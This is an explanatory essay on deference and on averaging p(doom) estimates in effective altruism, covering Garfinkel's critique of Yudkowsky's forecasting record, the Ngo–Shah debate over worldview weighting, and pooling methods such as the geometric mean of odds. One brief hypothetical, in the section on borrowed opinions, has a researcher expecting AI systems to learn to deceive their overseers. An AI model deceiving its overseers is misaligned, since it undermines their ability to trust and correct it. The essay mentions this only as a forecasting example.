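# Deferring to and combining p(doom) estimates in effective altruism

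## What does it mean to defer to someone else's p(doom)?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how a given amount of money or working time can do the most good. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign for farm animals and study pandemics, and many now work on the risk of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI. They often state their p(doom), the probability they assign to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term dates to about 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with close ties to the movement, and spread much more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4.

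A p(doom) is a credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Nobody has measured it the way an insurer measures the rate of house fires. We can check whether ordinary forecasters are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely come true, but we can't check this for forecasts of extinction. People also define p(doom) differently. Some mean the chance of doom by a certain date, and others mean the chance of doom if AI of a certain power arrives. Someone who says 15% in the conditional sense, and thinks such AI is 40% likely, is assigning only about a 6% probability to such AI arriving and doom following.

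People use p(doom) estimates to decide where to put their money and careers. In 2022 the Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, published its own estimate for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. It gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of AGI and go extinct or forfeit most of its potential, assuming AGI existed by 2070. It offered prizes for arguments that would move the figure down to 7% or up to 35%, since either would significantly change its thinking. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, one of effective altruism's main funders, ran a successor contest with $225,000 in prizes for six essays. A student choosing between AI safety and pandemic work also needs an estimate but can't fund a contest, and will usually settle on one partly by trusting someone else.

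### Deference, and the two numbers one person can hold

To defer is to adopt another person's view in place of, or in addition to, one's own independent judgement. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt distinguishes two reasons for deferring. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis defers about what is true, because the doctor is better placed to know. An employee who hangs a fire alarm where the boss wants it defers to authority, and may still think it belongs on another wall. The two are easy to confuse. For example, a team may assume that AGI is ten years away so that everyone can work to one plan, and a new recruit may come to believe it. Deference also comes in degrees, and the deference weight of another person's view is the share of influence one gives it relative to one's own.

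Anyone who defers even a little holds two credences. The inside view is the one they reach from their own reasoning, and the all-things-considered view is the one they hold after allowing for what others think. (Forecasters use "inside view" differently, to mean reasoning from the details of a case instead of from base rates.) In *Independent impressions*, Michael Aird, posting as MichaelA (2021), calls the inside view an "independent impression" and says it may take into account other people's reasons, but not the bare fact that they believe what they do. According to the forum's reference entry, *Independent impression*, the idea saw little use until about 2017, when several writers revived or reinvented it.

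Suppose Ana studies the arguments about AI for a year and arrives at a p(doom) of 40%. Ben does the same and arrives at 10%, but he thinks Ana's judgement is as good as his own, so he moves to the midpoint, 25%. Chloe then asks both of them, hears 40% and 25%, and averages these to 32.5%, assuming that the two estimates are independent. If Ben had told her his inside view of 10%, she would have reached 25%. Ana's estimate gets three quarters of the weight in Chloe's average, though Chloe meant to weight Ana and Ben equally. She cannot correct this without knowing which of his two numbers Ben gave her.

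Gregory Lewis raised this problem of double-counting in *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) and concluded that publishing the inside view is usually more helpful. Claire Zabel, replying in the comments, preferred that people state both views, or failing that, the inside view alone. Some people adjust what they say for this reason. A commenter under *Broad timelines*, a post on when powerful AI will arrive, explained that the probabilities given there were closer to their non-deferring view, to avoid "deference cascades". The commenter found it hard to separate their deferring and non-deferring views, because they had formed the latter by talking to a wide range of people.

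### The case for deferring

The case for deferring rests mostly on limited time. TsviBT (2025) argues in *The problem of graceful deference* that a person can become expert on almost any small set of questions, but not on most of the questions they care about, such as which vaccine to take, what tariffs do, or whether a given car rental firm is any good. P(doom) is harder to judge than most of these because a careful estimate draws on machine learning, economics, the politics of AI companies and the history of technology, and few people know even two of those well.

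Lewis went much further than "defer when busy". He defended strong epistemic modesty, the position that people should give their own view no more weight than the views of others who are equally well placed. His main argument is from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of trees and have shared all their evidence, but they still disagree over whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 80% and Beatrice's is 40%. An outsider who knows only this should say 60%, having no reason to favour either. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so they should say 60% too. Adam might object that he finds the leaf shape convincing, but his 80% already reflects it, so adding it again would count it twice.

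The argument is stronger when more people are involved. If their errors are independent and scatter evenly around the truth, the expected error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so the average of ten people's estimates is off by about a third as much as one person's estimate. Where others are better judges, Lewis thinks a person should move most or all of the way to their view, as someone with a sundial should defer to someone with an atomic clock.

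The main objection to modesty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and around whose writing the "rationalist" community of LessWrong grew up. Lewis reduced the objection to two claims, that in a fair number of fields the incentives are so bad that recognised experts do worse than a careful outsider would, and that a careful outsider can reliably tell which fields those are. If both are true, modesty reduces accuracy. Lewis thought the proper test was a track record, and he was unimpressed by the rationalists' record, which he saw as one big success, on AI, and little else. He also noted that the Bank of Japan example in Yudkowsky's book on the subject came from a recognised authority anyway. Another commenter thought the same record was strong and counted it as evidence against modesty.

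That exchange settles less about p(doom) than it might. Taking AI seriously early was a real success, and it counts against anyone who would have deferred to the experts who ignored the subject. But that success is as consistent with a p(doom) of 5% as with one of 95%.

Modesty also requires someone to pick the experts, a difficulty Lewis acknowledged in general terms. He observed that in the early 1940s, explosives specialists would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude stronger than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it could. On AI catastrophe, the candidates include machine-learning researchers, professional forecasters and people who have spent years working on AI risk. Machine-learning researchers are practised at building systems, not at predicting their effects on the world, and the people working on AI risk are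 partly self-selected for being worried about it. Choosing among these groups takes some judgement about the arguments, which modesty was supposed to make unnecessary.

A commenter called Emrik also objected in another forum thread, on mathematical grounds, that splitting the difference is right when two people have interpreted the same evidence differently but wrong when they hold different evidence. Suppose both start at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9 (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not). One person then sees evidence that raises their estimate to 50%, or even odds. The other sees entirely separate evidence that raises theirs to 40%, or 2 to 3, which multiplies their odds by six. The first person should now multiply their own even odds by six, which gives about 86%, whereas averaging would lower their estimate to 45%. Real disputes about p(doom)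 are mostly closer to the shared-evidence case, like Lewis's oak tree, because the participants have read many of the same essays, but nobody knows how close.

### What borrowed opinions cost

Someone who defers to another person's p(doom) takes on the number without the reasoning behind it. Suppose a researcher gives 30% because she expects AI systems to learn to deceive their overseers and thinks the overseers will probably miss it. If a new result shows that overseers catch deception more often than she assumed, she can work out how much to lower her estimate. Someone who holds 30% only because she said so can't tell whether the result bears on it. He has to wait for her to give a new estimate, and if he got the old one second-hand, the new one may take a long time to reach him.

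Deference also harms the group, because people who copy one another look like independent sources. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that this had happened with AI timelines, or estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Clarke guessed that nearly everything the community knew about timelines might come from the same ten or so people, while listeners updated on each repetition as if it were new evidence. Clarke expected this to cause overconfidence and to make small groups converge on a figure only because their members talk to each other, and thought p(doom) probably had the same problem. Clarke then tested the suspicion with a small survey, *Deference on AI timelines* (2023).

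Evan Gaensbauer gave an example in the comments. In 2018, more than a dozen people told him that AI would imminently pass some threshold. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted were saying it. He spoke to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, but nothing in what the original dozen said showed that they were mostly repeating one source.

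Asking for reasons helps less than one might hope. Emrik pointed out in the same discussion that when an impressive person gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may believe they are weighing the reasons when they are trusting the person. The reasons are also likely to be one-sided, because people rarely volunteer the counterarguments.

Copying other people's estimates can make sense for each person but leave the group worse off. One commenter on *In defence of epistemic modesty* described unpublished simulations in which members of a crowd take turns guessing a cow's weight, each blending their own observation with the average guess so far. The more weight they gave the average, the more slowly the crowd approached the right answer. Yet as long as that weight was below about 78%, any single member did best by ignoring their own observation and repeating the average. The exact figure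 depends on the model, but the conflict between being accurate oneself and giving the group new information does not. This conflict is one argument for letting at least some people act on their inside views, because if everyone plans around the same blended number, nobody works on the less likely scenarios.

### Does effective altruism defer too much?

Joey Savoie, a co-founder of the charity incubator Charity Entrepreneurship, thought many people in effective altruism deferred too much. In *Deference Culture in EA* (2022), he traced the habit to the movement's roots in charity evaluation, where donors do achieve most by trusting a full-time research team. He argued that people should defer less as they learn more. In his view, a newcomer with a settled career does well to give to the charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, but someone with years in the movement who knows of overlooked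 opportunities wastes that knowledge by leaving the decision to professional grantmakers. He would also defer less on questions that depend on values, such as how much animals count.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, doubted that effective altruists defer more than the graduate students and law students he had known. He suggested they might only be much more likely to say when they are deferring, because their culture expects people to give reasons and counts another person's judgement as one. A commenter named Judith replied that the fair comparison was with the standards the movement professes. Kokotajlo agreed and added that he wished people deferred less, especially on AI timelines. None of them had data on how much other communities defer, so the comparison between communities rests on impressions.

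Stefan Schubert disagreed, arguing that humans overrate their own beliefs by default and that effective altruists have probably not corrected for this enough. Joey replied that hours of thought are a poor proxy for being right when an institute hires people who already share its outlook. He also named two projects, Charity Entrepreneurship and FTX, that he considered enormously valuable and that experienced people had advised against. FTX went bankrupt amid fraud five months later.

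### Following Yudkowsky, and saying so

Asked in 2016 why he was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, TsviBT would give an elaborate account of how it might one day help people set an AI's values. He now wishes he had begun with the plainer truth: "Mainly because Yudkowsky has been working on that". Many others followed Yudkowsky too. TsviBT thinks the field put too much into technical research and too little into what he calls social victory, persuading everyone not to build AGI. He blames a correlated failure caused by deference, though he considers Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on the subject.

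TsviBT argues that people can keep deferring so long as they say that they are. A listener who hears "I think X, mainly because Yudkowsky thinks X" can check whether Yudkowsky does think X, and can argue with him instead of with a vague consensus. A companion post, *Tools for deferring gracefully* (2025), recommends saying where you got an idea, referring anyone who challenges a belief you hold on trust to the person you trust, and naming what would make you stop trusting that person, such as a run of plausible arguments that later proved wrong. It also recommends that people who adjust a probability for others' opinions give the unadjusted one as well. When a commenter worried that this would excuse people from defending their beliefs, TsviBT replied that one can give both the real cause of a belief and the best argument for it.

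Wei Dai, who has long written about decision theory and AI risk, thought the example undercut the lesson. He wrote that someone about to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first. He listed errors by Yudkowsky that he had argued against at the time, including the belief that a small team could win a race to build safe AI and a confident style that invited the deference. He also suggested that people had confused skill at explaining the background to a problem with skill at choosing a strategy for it. TsviBT replied that each of the questions would take a career, that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less, and that it is worth learning to defer with less harm because nobody can stop deferring altogether.

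I think Dai has the stronger argument on this example. Disclosure would have made the bet on technical work easier to criticise, but a field in which everyone openly followed Yudkowsky would still have made the same bet. The field could have spread its bets only if people had worked out the strategy for themselves. The far larger number of people who will never work on AI full time can't follow Dai's advice, so they still have to decide whose judgement to rely on. Dispute over whether Yudkowsky's judgement should rank highly had already begun in 2022, when the researcher Ben Garfinkel reviewed his past predictions.

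## Should Yudkowsky's track record lower the weight given to his estimate?

In spring 2022 Yudkowsky posted an essay on LessWrong, usually called "Death with Dignity", that treated extinction by AI as almost certain. It contained no significant new arguments but frightened many readers, and Garfinkel took this as a sign that people were relying on Yudkowsky's word. That June, in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel argued that people estimating AI risk should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject at length.

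Someone can accept this and still agree with much of what Yudkowsky writes. Garfinkel recommended studying Yudkowsky's arguments, and thought AI might deserve more attention than any other existential risk (a risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster). He also pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against it. Garfinkel himself put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century from misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend) at a low to mid single-digit percentage, though he said his estimate moved around a lot.

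When two estimates are as far apart as 99% and 4%, their average depends mostly on how much weight each gets. Equal weights give 51.5%, while giving the 99% estimate a tenth of the weight gives 13.5%. Garfinkel worried that an inflated estimate would lead people to neglect other risks, make newcomers anxious, and cause outsiders to dismiss the community as a cult.

### The six examples

Garfinkel called his examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would surely make Yudkowsky look better. He counted two of them as clear misses, including a prediction Yudkowsky made in 1999, aged about 20. Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) by 2010, and thought it would cause human extinction by default. As Garfinkel understood it, this was a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute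 (MIRI), which at first aimed to build a superintelligent AI before nanotechnology arrived.

The other clear miss was a 2001 guess by Yudkowsky's team that that AI would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also sponsored a new programming language, Flare, whose documentation promised solutions to problems that no other language could realistically handle. Garfinkel had the impression that the technical work of those years had not held up well, though he admitted he had not properly read some of it.

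Garfinkel thought three further cases were disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky pictured a small team in a basement finding a few deep insights and writing an AI clever enough to reprogram itself and improve explosively. Hanson thought he was underrating computing power and data. Garfinkel judged that the deep learning of the following decade, which used enormous amounts of both, fitted Hanson's view better, and that Yudkowsky's reasons were too weak for so extreme a forecast. Those reasons included the size of the human genome, which takes up less than a gigabyte, and the large gap in achievement between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky put down to a small difference in brain architecture. Hanson had misses too, such as his praise for Cyc, a project far from deep learning that now looks like a dead end.

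Garfinkel's next case was Yudkowsky's p(doom) in the early 2010s, which Yudkowsky remembers as around 50%. The arguments of the time relied on a very sudden takeoff, a jump from modest AI to overwhelmingly powerful AI, and Garfinkel thought they had too many gaps to support such a number. His last case was Yudkowsky's use of coherence arguments. These draw conclusions about how advanced AI will behave from a theorem that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of some quantity. Several researchers, including Rohin Shah, had since argued that the theorem implies little or nothing about how advanced AI will behave.

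Garfinkel's sixth example was a complaint that Yudkowsky had never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken the other mistakes into account, and that he tended to write as if his forecasting record were very good.

### What a list of misses can prove

The longest hostile reply compared the nanotechnology forecast to a bad high-school essay. On his website, Yudkowsky asks readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. The commenter added that Yudkowsky presented the 2001 passage about AI as only a guess, and that the disputable cases can't be unacknowledged errors because Yudkowsky still believes those arguments, as the commenter did.

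Another participant answered, correctly, that disowning a prediction does not remove it from the record. But a forecaster who has visibly learned from a mistake is less likely to repeat it, so Garfinkel asked where Yudkowsky had drawn lessons from the nanotechnology scare. The commenter quoted an imaginary dialogue from a later essay, in which Yudkowsky discusses "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 had predicted superhuman AI in 2020 and nanotechnological war before 2015. The character representing Yudkowsky admits the predictions were wrong and says that almost nobody then put probability distributions on such things. This weakens the sixth example but doesn't refute it, because Yudkowsky blames the methods of the day without considering whether he might be making the same kind of error about AI.

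Garfinkel defended his use of the nanotechnology example in reflections he posted after the discussion. He argued that many 20-year-olds write foolish essays, but very few conclude that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then spend years working to prevent it. He added that the forecast has the same form as Yudkowsky's current one about AI.

He conceded other points. He called the post's central thesis under-supported. Yudkowsky had probably thought about AI risk longer than anyone and had developed many of the original arguments, and the post asserted, without showing why, that a poor forecasting record at least cancelled this out. He also explained how he had chosen the examples. Some years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and formed the impression that one dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He picked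 the cases that came to mind and labelled them cherry-picked because he couldn't defend the claim that they were representative. After reading the replies, he thought he might drop the coherence arguments altogether.

Garfinkel's selection of examples matters more than his caveats suggest. A list of misses can show that someone sometimes makes large, confident errors, but not how often. Garfinkel's thesis also compares Yudkowsky with other serious thinkers about AI risk, but all the evidence is about Yudkowsky. The hostile commenter claimed to be able to write a more damaging post about any other central figure in effective altruism, but nobody tried, so the comparison remains open.

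Garfinkel still held that the examples suggest a bias towards dramatic and overconfident predictions, and that originating an idea doesn't make someone a reliable judge of how likely it is to be true. He gave the example that the first person to take seriously the theory that covid leaked from a laboratory isn't necessarily the best person to ask whether it is correct. Garfinkel would defer somewhat more to pioneers because they have usually thought about their subject for longest. But they may be attached to their theory, and they may have been early because they are too easily convinced. People who were dismissive at first and were later persuaded have at least shown that they can change their minds.

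### Original thinkers and accurate ones

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that many people were paying too much attention to Yudkowsky's views, but he downvoted the post. He argued that breaking new ground leads to a mixed record, and that most people without one have avoided it by never making a big claim, in large part because they didn't have the early insights. He thought that hindsight makes those insights look easy, and that effective altruism's movement towards Yudkowsky's position over ten years was better evidence about him than anything on Garfinkel's list. He would defer to the general direction of Yudkowsky's views more than to almost anyone's, while allowing for overconfidence.

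Garfinkel replied that Ngo had addressed whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative, which is a separate question from whether his probabilities deserve unusual weight. By 2022 the community already accepted that AI risk was worth taking seriously, and it needed to know whether the risk was nearer 5% or 99%.

Garfinkel has the stronger case on that narrower question, because Ngo's evidence is mostly about finding the right subject. Ngo's one argument that bears directly on the probabilities is that people who publish their inside views will look worse calibrated than people who publish all-things-considered views, because the second group has already moderated its numbers by listening to others. Marking down the first group would reward those who add least to the discussion. This may partly excuse Yudkowsky's extreme numbers, but it gives a listener no reason to adopt them, because if 99%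 is an inside view, the listener still has to allow for everyone who disagrees with it.

### How much can the weight change a decision?

Shah, who also works on AI safety, thought Ngo was seeing the problem as a researcher would. Shah argued that someone looking for new ideas mainly needs to know which arguments to read, but a funder deciding today whether to move money from biosecurity to AI needs numbers. Ngo doubted that the numbers would change many funding decisions, since doubling or halving one of Yudkowsky's probabilities would rarely affect whether a grant was made.

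Shah's counterexample was biosecurity work meant to prevent extinction. If AI is going to kill everyone anyway, preventing an engineered pandemic saves nobody in the long run, so the work matters only if AI does not kill everyone. Shah had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put doom at 99.99%, which would divide the work's value by 10,000. Shah's own p(doom) was below 50%, which cuts the value by less than half. Small differences near 100% change the result greatly, since a p(doom) of 99% divides the value by 100 and one of 90% divides it by only 10. Shah revised his guess when another participant doubted the reported figure.

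Ngo answered with a calculation about a hypothetical organisation to help Yudkowsky get more work done. He supposed that its value depends mostly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research agenda are correct. Yudkowsky gives them 90%, Ngo gives them 10%, and for simplicity every other researcher agrees with Ngo. A funder who treats Yudkowsky as one ordinary researcher among many will then put the claims at about 0.1. A funder who thinks more of him might halve his 90% to correct for overconfidence and give the result a deference weight of 30%:

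0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation looks about twice as valuable to the second funder as to the first, and Ngo thought a factor of two was small next to the other uncertainties in funding AI safety.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. By the same method, someone who is 70% sure that the advocates of deworming children are right and someone who is 50% sure can differ by a factor of only 1.4 about how deworming compares with giving cash. Yet people in effective altruism routinely find that one charity does ten or a hundred times as much good as another. He thought Ngo should have compared two uses of the money instead of rating one on its own.

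Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different assumptions. Shah's 10,000-fold cut applies to someone who fully adopts the 99.99% estimate. A funder who gives that figure a weight of 30%, and gives the other 70% to an estimate of 50%, puts the chance of escaping doom at 0.3 × 0.0001 + 0.7 × 0.5, or about 35%. Biosecurity work then loses roughly two thirds of its value. Even a 90% weight on Yudkowsky's figure would cut that value only about 20-fold. Ngo's instinct therefore holds in this example, at least for people who combine probabilities by simple averaging. It fails when the disagreement is over how much good a project would do. If Yudkowsky rated a project at 1,000 units of good and everyone else rated it at 1, a 30% weight on his view would give an average of about 300, almost all of it from his estimate. Ngo's calculation varied only the probability of being right, so it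 didn't cover this kind of disagreement.

### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Ngo eventually concluded that the mistake was averaging people's beliefs at all. In *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (July 2022), he proposed working out what to do under each worldview and then combining those recommendations. A worldview here is any set of opinions that a person can consult separately from the others, such as an ideology, a scientific school of thought or a friend's outlook.

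His main example is applying to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. On one worldview, you will probably get in and probably regret it, while on another you will almost certainly be rejected but would love the place. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of admission is 90% on the first view and 10% on the second, and the chance of being happy there is 10% and 90%. Each view then gives a 9% chance of getting in and being happy, so neither justifies spending much effort on the application. Averaging the two questions separately ignores the fact that the view that is optimistic about admission is pessimistic about happiness. It gives 50% for each, and hence a 25% chance of both, which makes applying look far more attractive than it does on either view.

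For harder cases, Ngo suggested imagining a parliament in which each worldview has a delegate, with votes in proportion to how much you trust its advice. The delegates trade influence over decisions they care little about for influence over the ones they care about most. When the decision is how to spend a budget, each delegate could receive a share. Overconfidence does less damage to a thinker's standing under this scheme, because someone who puts the chance of a nanotechnology breakthrough at 90% when it is really 50% would probably recommend working on nanotechnology at either probability.

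Shah accepted this as a reasonable model of deference, but pointed out that someone still has to decide how many votes each worldview gets. Cutting a worldview's weight from 50% to 30% moves a fifth of the budget, and raising it from 10% to 20% doubles what its supporters can spend. Ngo hoped that bargaining would soften such changes. Shah doubted it, because every worldview can use money and time, and both are limited.

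Track record matters again when deciding how many votes each person should get. Ngo would ideally judge people by how well their past advice would have worked, and he credited Yudkowsky with getting people to start technical work on AI safety much earlier. Shah agreed that this would be the best guide if anyone could measure it. He scored it 7 out of 10 for how well it tracks a person's future usefulness, but 1 out of 10 for ease of measurement. Stated beliefs scored 3 and 5 on the same measures. People state many beliefs but give little advice that anyone can check, so in practice Shah would still look at their beliefs, including the ones Garfinkel collected.

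A LessWrong commenter raised a different objection, that the approach treats each worldview as a unit without examining what it contains. In the commenter's experience, a worldview supports strong predictions on only a few matters, so two worldviews seldom conflict, and when they do, one should examine them to find out why. Ngo replied that broad worldviews conflict on exactly the questions that matter here. Yudkowsky believes no available combination of methods will make advanced AI safe, while most other researchers in the field believe some combination will. The commenter thought the honest response was to note that one of the two views must be wrong in this case and admit not knowing which.

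That is good advice for a researcher, but following it requires the study that people avoid by deferring. Ngo's proposal suits a large funder better than it suits most others. A foundation can give a fifth of its money to projects Yudkowsky would favour, but a student has only one career to put into either AI safety or pandemic work.

### The record since 2022

Yudkowsky has since beaten Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who is much less pessimistic than he is, on one forecast that both had put in writing. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano gave it 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year through 2025.

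In July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI's model got the same score, and Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog note that both systems failed only on problem 6. Christiano's rule usually counts that problem as the hardest, so the 2025 results did not contradict his 4% forecast for an AI solving the hardest problem. He later confirmed that Yudkowsky had done better on the gold forecast.

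The win is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's forecasting skill than it sounds. He gave the event a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so by Bayes' rule an observer should double the odds that Yudkowsky is the better forecaster. Someone who had trusted them equally would now give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight and Christiano one third. Had no AI won gold, the ratio would have been 92% to 84%, and the odds would have shifted towards Christiano by only about a tenth. Christiano first proposed adjusting people's weights by these amounts, then moved the suggestion to a footnote and said it would be reasonable to update very little, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter believed that most people working in deep learning would have given a probability above 16%, in which case the result favours Yudkowsky over Christiano but not over the field.

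The research group Epoch AI also argued that systems from the previous year had already been performing at about the gold-medal level. That limits what anyone should have learned about AI from the medal in July 2025, but it doesn't affect the comparison between two forecasts made in 2021. The larger problem is that one result is weak evidence, and the two men found no other clear disagreement that would be resolved soon. Yudkowsky did name events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on that, but noted that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended.

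Newer evidence also bears on the debate with Hanson. AI has begun to speed up its own development, as Yudkowsky expected, though inside a large company and over many months. METR, which evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that research at Anthropic, a leading AI company, had accelerated over the past year, and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half, arguing that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. The calculation assumes that progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If that is roughly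 right, doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, and an AI that could copy itself freely but not obtain more chips would improve much more slowly than the one Yudkowsky described in 2008.

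## Which average should combine several probabilities?

Someone who has decided how far to trust each forecaster still has to turn their estimates into one number, and the choice of average can change that number several-fold. Suppose three people you trust equally put p(doom) at 1%, 10% and 90%. The obvious method is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by how many there are:

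(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

This gives 34%. The median, or middle estimate, gives 10%.

A less familiar method first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so the three estimates become 1/99, 1/9 and 9. The geometric mean of odds multiplies everyone's odds, takes the n-th root, and turns the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = pooled odds / (1 + pooled odds)

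Here the odds of 1/9 and 9 cancel, leaving the cube root of 1/99. This gives pooled odds of about 0.216, or a probability of 18%. Many writers call this method "averaging the log odds", which is equivalent. Extremizing then raises the pooled odds to a power above 1, which pushes the result away from 50%.

Now suppose the least worried forecaster says 0.01% instead of 1%.

| Method | 1%, 10%, 90% | 0.01%, 10%, 90% |
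|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 34% | 33% |
| Median | 10% | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18% | 4.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with a power of 1.5 | 9% | 1% |

If one of three people lowers their probability by a factor of a hundred, the geometric mean falls by about three quarters. Much of the argument about averages is over whether one person's estimate should affect the result that much.

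### The case for the geometric mean of odds

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded Epoch AI, recommended that effective altruists use the geometric mean of odds by default. He imagined an outsider who gives an event a 10% chance and an insider with private information who gives it 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it stays there if the insider lowers their estimate to 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds drops from 1.04% to 0.33%, so it still reflects the strength of the insider's evidence.

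Alex Mennen, who argued for the opposite rule in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, thought this example was cheating, because if you know that the insider knows more, you should give the insider more weight whichever average you use. He also denied that extreme numbers always reflect strong evidence. If two people predict the next 20 flips of a coin, one might give every possible sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence 10%. The second person is claiming to know something remarkable about the coin, even though one in a million is the more extreme number.

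Sevilla's main theoretical argument concerns new evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a person multiplies their odds by L, the number of times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If everyone agrees on L, the pooled odds change like this:

before: (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

after: (L·o₁ × … × L·oₙ)^(1/n) = L × (o₁ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

Statisticians call a pooling method externally Bayesian if a group gets the same answer whether it pools first and then updates or updates first and then pools. The arithmetic mean lacks this property. For example, if a group averages estimates of 1%, 10% and 90%, it gets 34%, and evidence that doubles the odds of doom then raises this to 50%. If each member updates on that evidence first, the estimates become 2%, 18% and 95%, and their mean is only 38%.

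Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, a philosophical survey, doubt that external Bayesianity is worth having. In their example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on horses. Daniel thinks Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks she probably lost. The newspaper reports that she won. Daniel now has the better record, so his opinion on today's race should gain weight, but external Bayesianity requires the weights to stay the same.

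The arithmetic mean becomes consistent once each person's weight changes in proportion to the probability they gave the evidence. In the doom example, the forecaster at 90% gave the evidence the highest probability, so that person's weight rises from 33% to 47%. The weighted mean of the updated estimates is then 50%, the same as from pooling first. External Bayesianity is a weak reason to prefer the geometric mean because, as Mennen also complained, it depends on ignoring what the evidence shows about the forecasters.

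### What the tests measured

Sevilla relied more on tests than on theory. Most of those tests use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who says 50% always scores 0.25.

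*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) compared methods of combining forecasts that about 1,300 people made on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean and the median, and an extremized version did even better.

Simon M, a commenter on Sevilla's post, then tested several averages on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The median question had 78 forecasters. When he gave recent forecasts more weight, the geometric mean of odds scored 0.116, the median 0.121 and the arithmetic mean 0.122 (lower is better). Without that weighting, they scored 0.130, 0.134 and 0.138. Even the worst weighted average beat the best unweighted one, so weighting mattered more than the choice of average. Metaculus's own prediction, which also favoured forecasters with good records,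 scored 0.110 on a slightly smaller set of questions.

Mennen suggested that the geometric mean did better because it usually gives answers further from 50% than the arithmetic mean does. The forecasters in these tests had been underconfident, so any method that pushed their answers away from 50% would have scored well. Sevilla tested this by extremizing each average with roughly the power that gave it the best score. On 899 Metaculus questions, the geometric mean then scored 0.111 and the arithmetic mean 0.112. Five sixths of the original gap had disappeared, so Mennen was mostly right.

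Later results leave the same ambiguity. In *Forecast Aggregation via Recalibration*, Turner and colleagues (2014) corrected each person's judgements for past over- or underconfidence, then averaged the log odds. This improved the Brier score by 26.7% over simple averaging, but the correction may account for much of the gain. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), researchers ran an AI forecaster five times on each question. They proved that the arithmetic mean of the five answers can't have a worse Brier score than the average of the five runs' scores. They still preferred averaging log odds on one benchmark because that worked better there, and called the preference "empirical, not formal".

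### Probabilities that don't add up

The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. In Mennen's example, there are three such events and three experts. Each expert gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the others. By symmetry, every event should get a third. The geometric mean gives each event odds of (1 × 1/3 × 1/3)^(1/3), or about 0.48, which is a probability of 32.5%. The three probabilities add up to about 97%.

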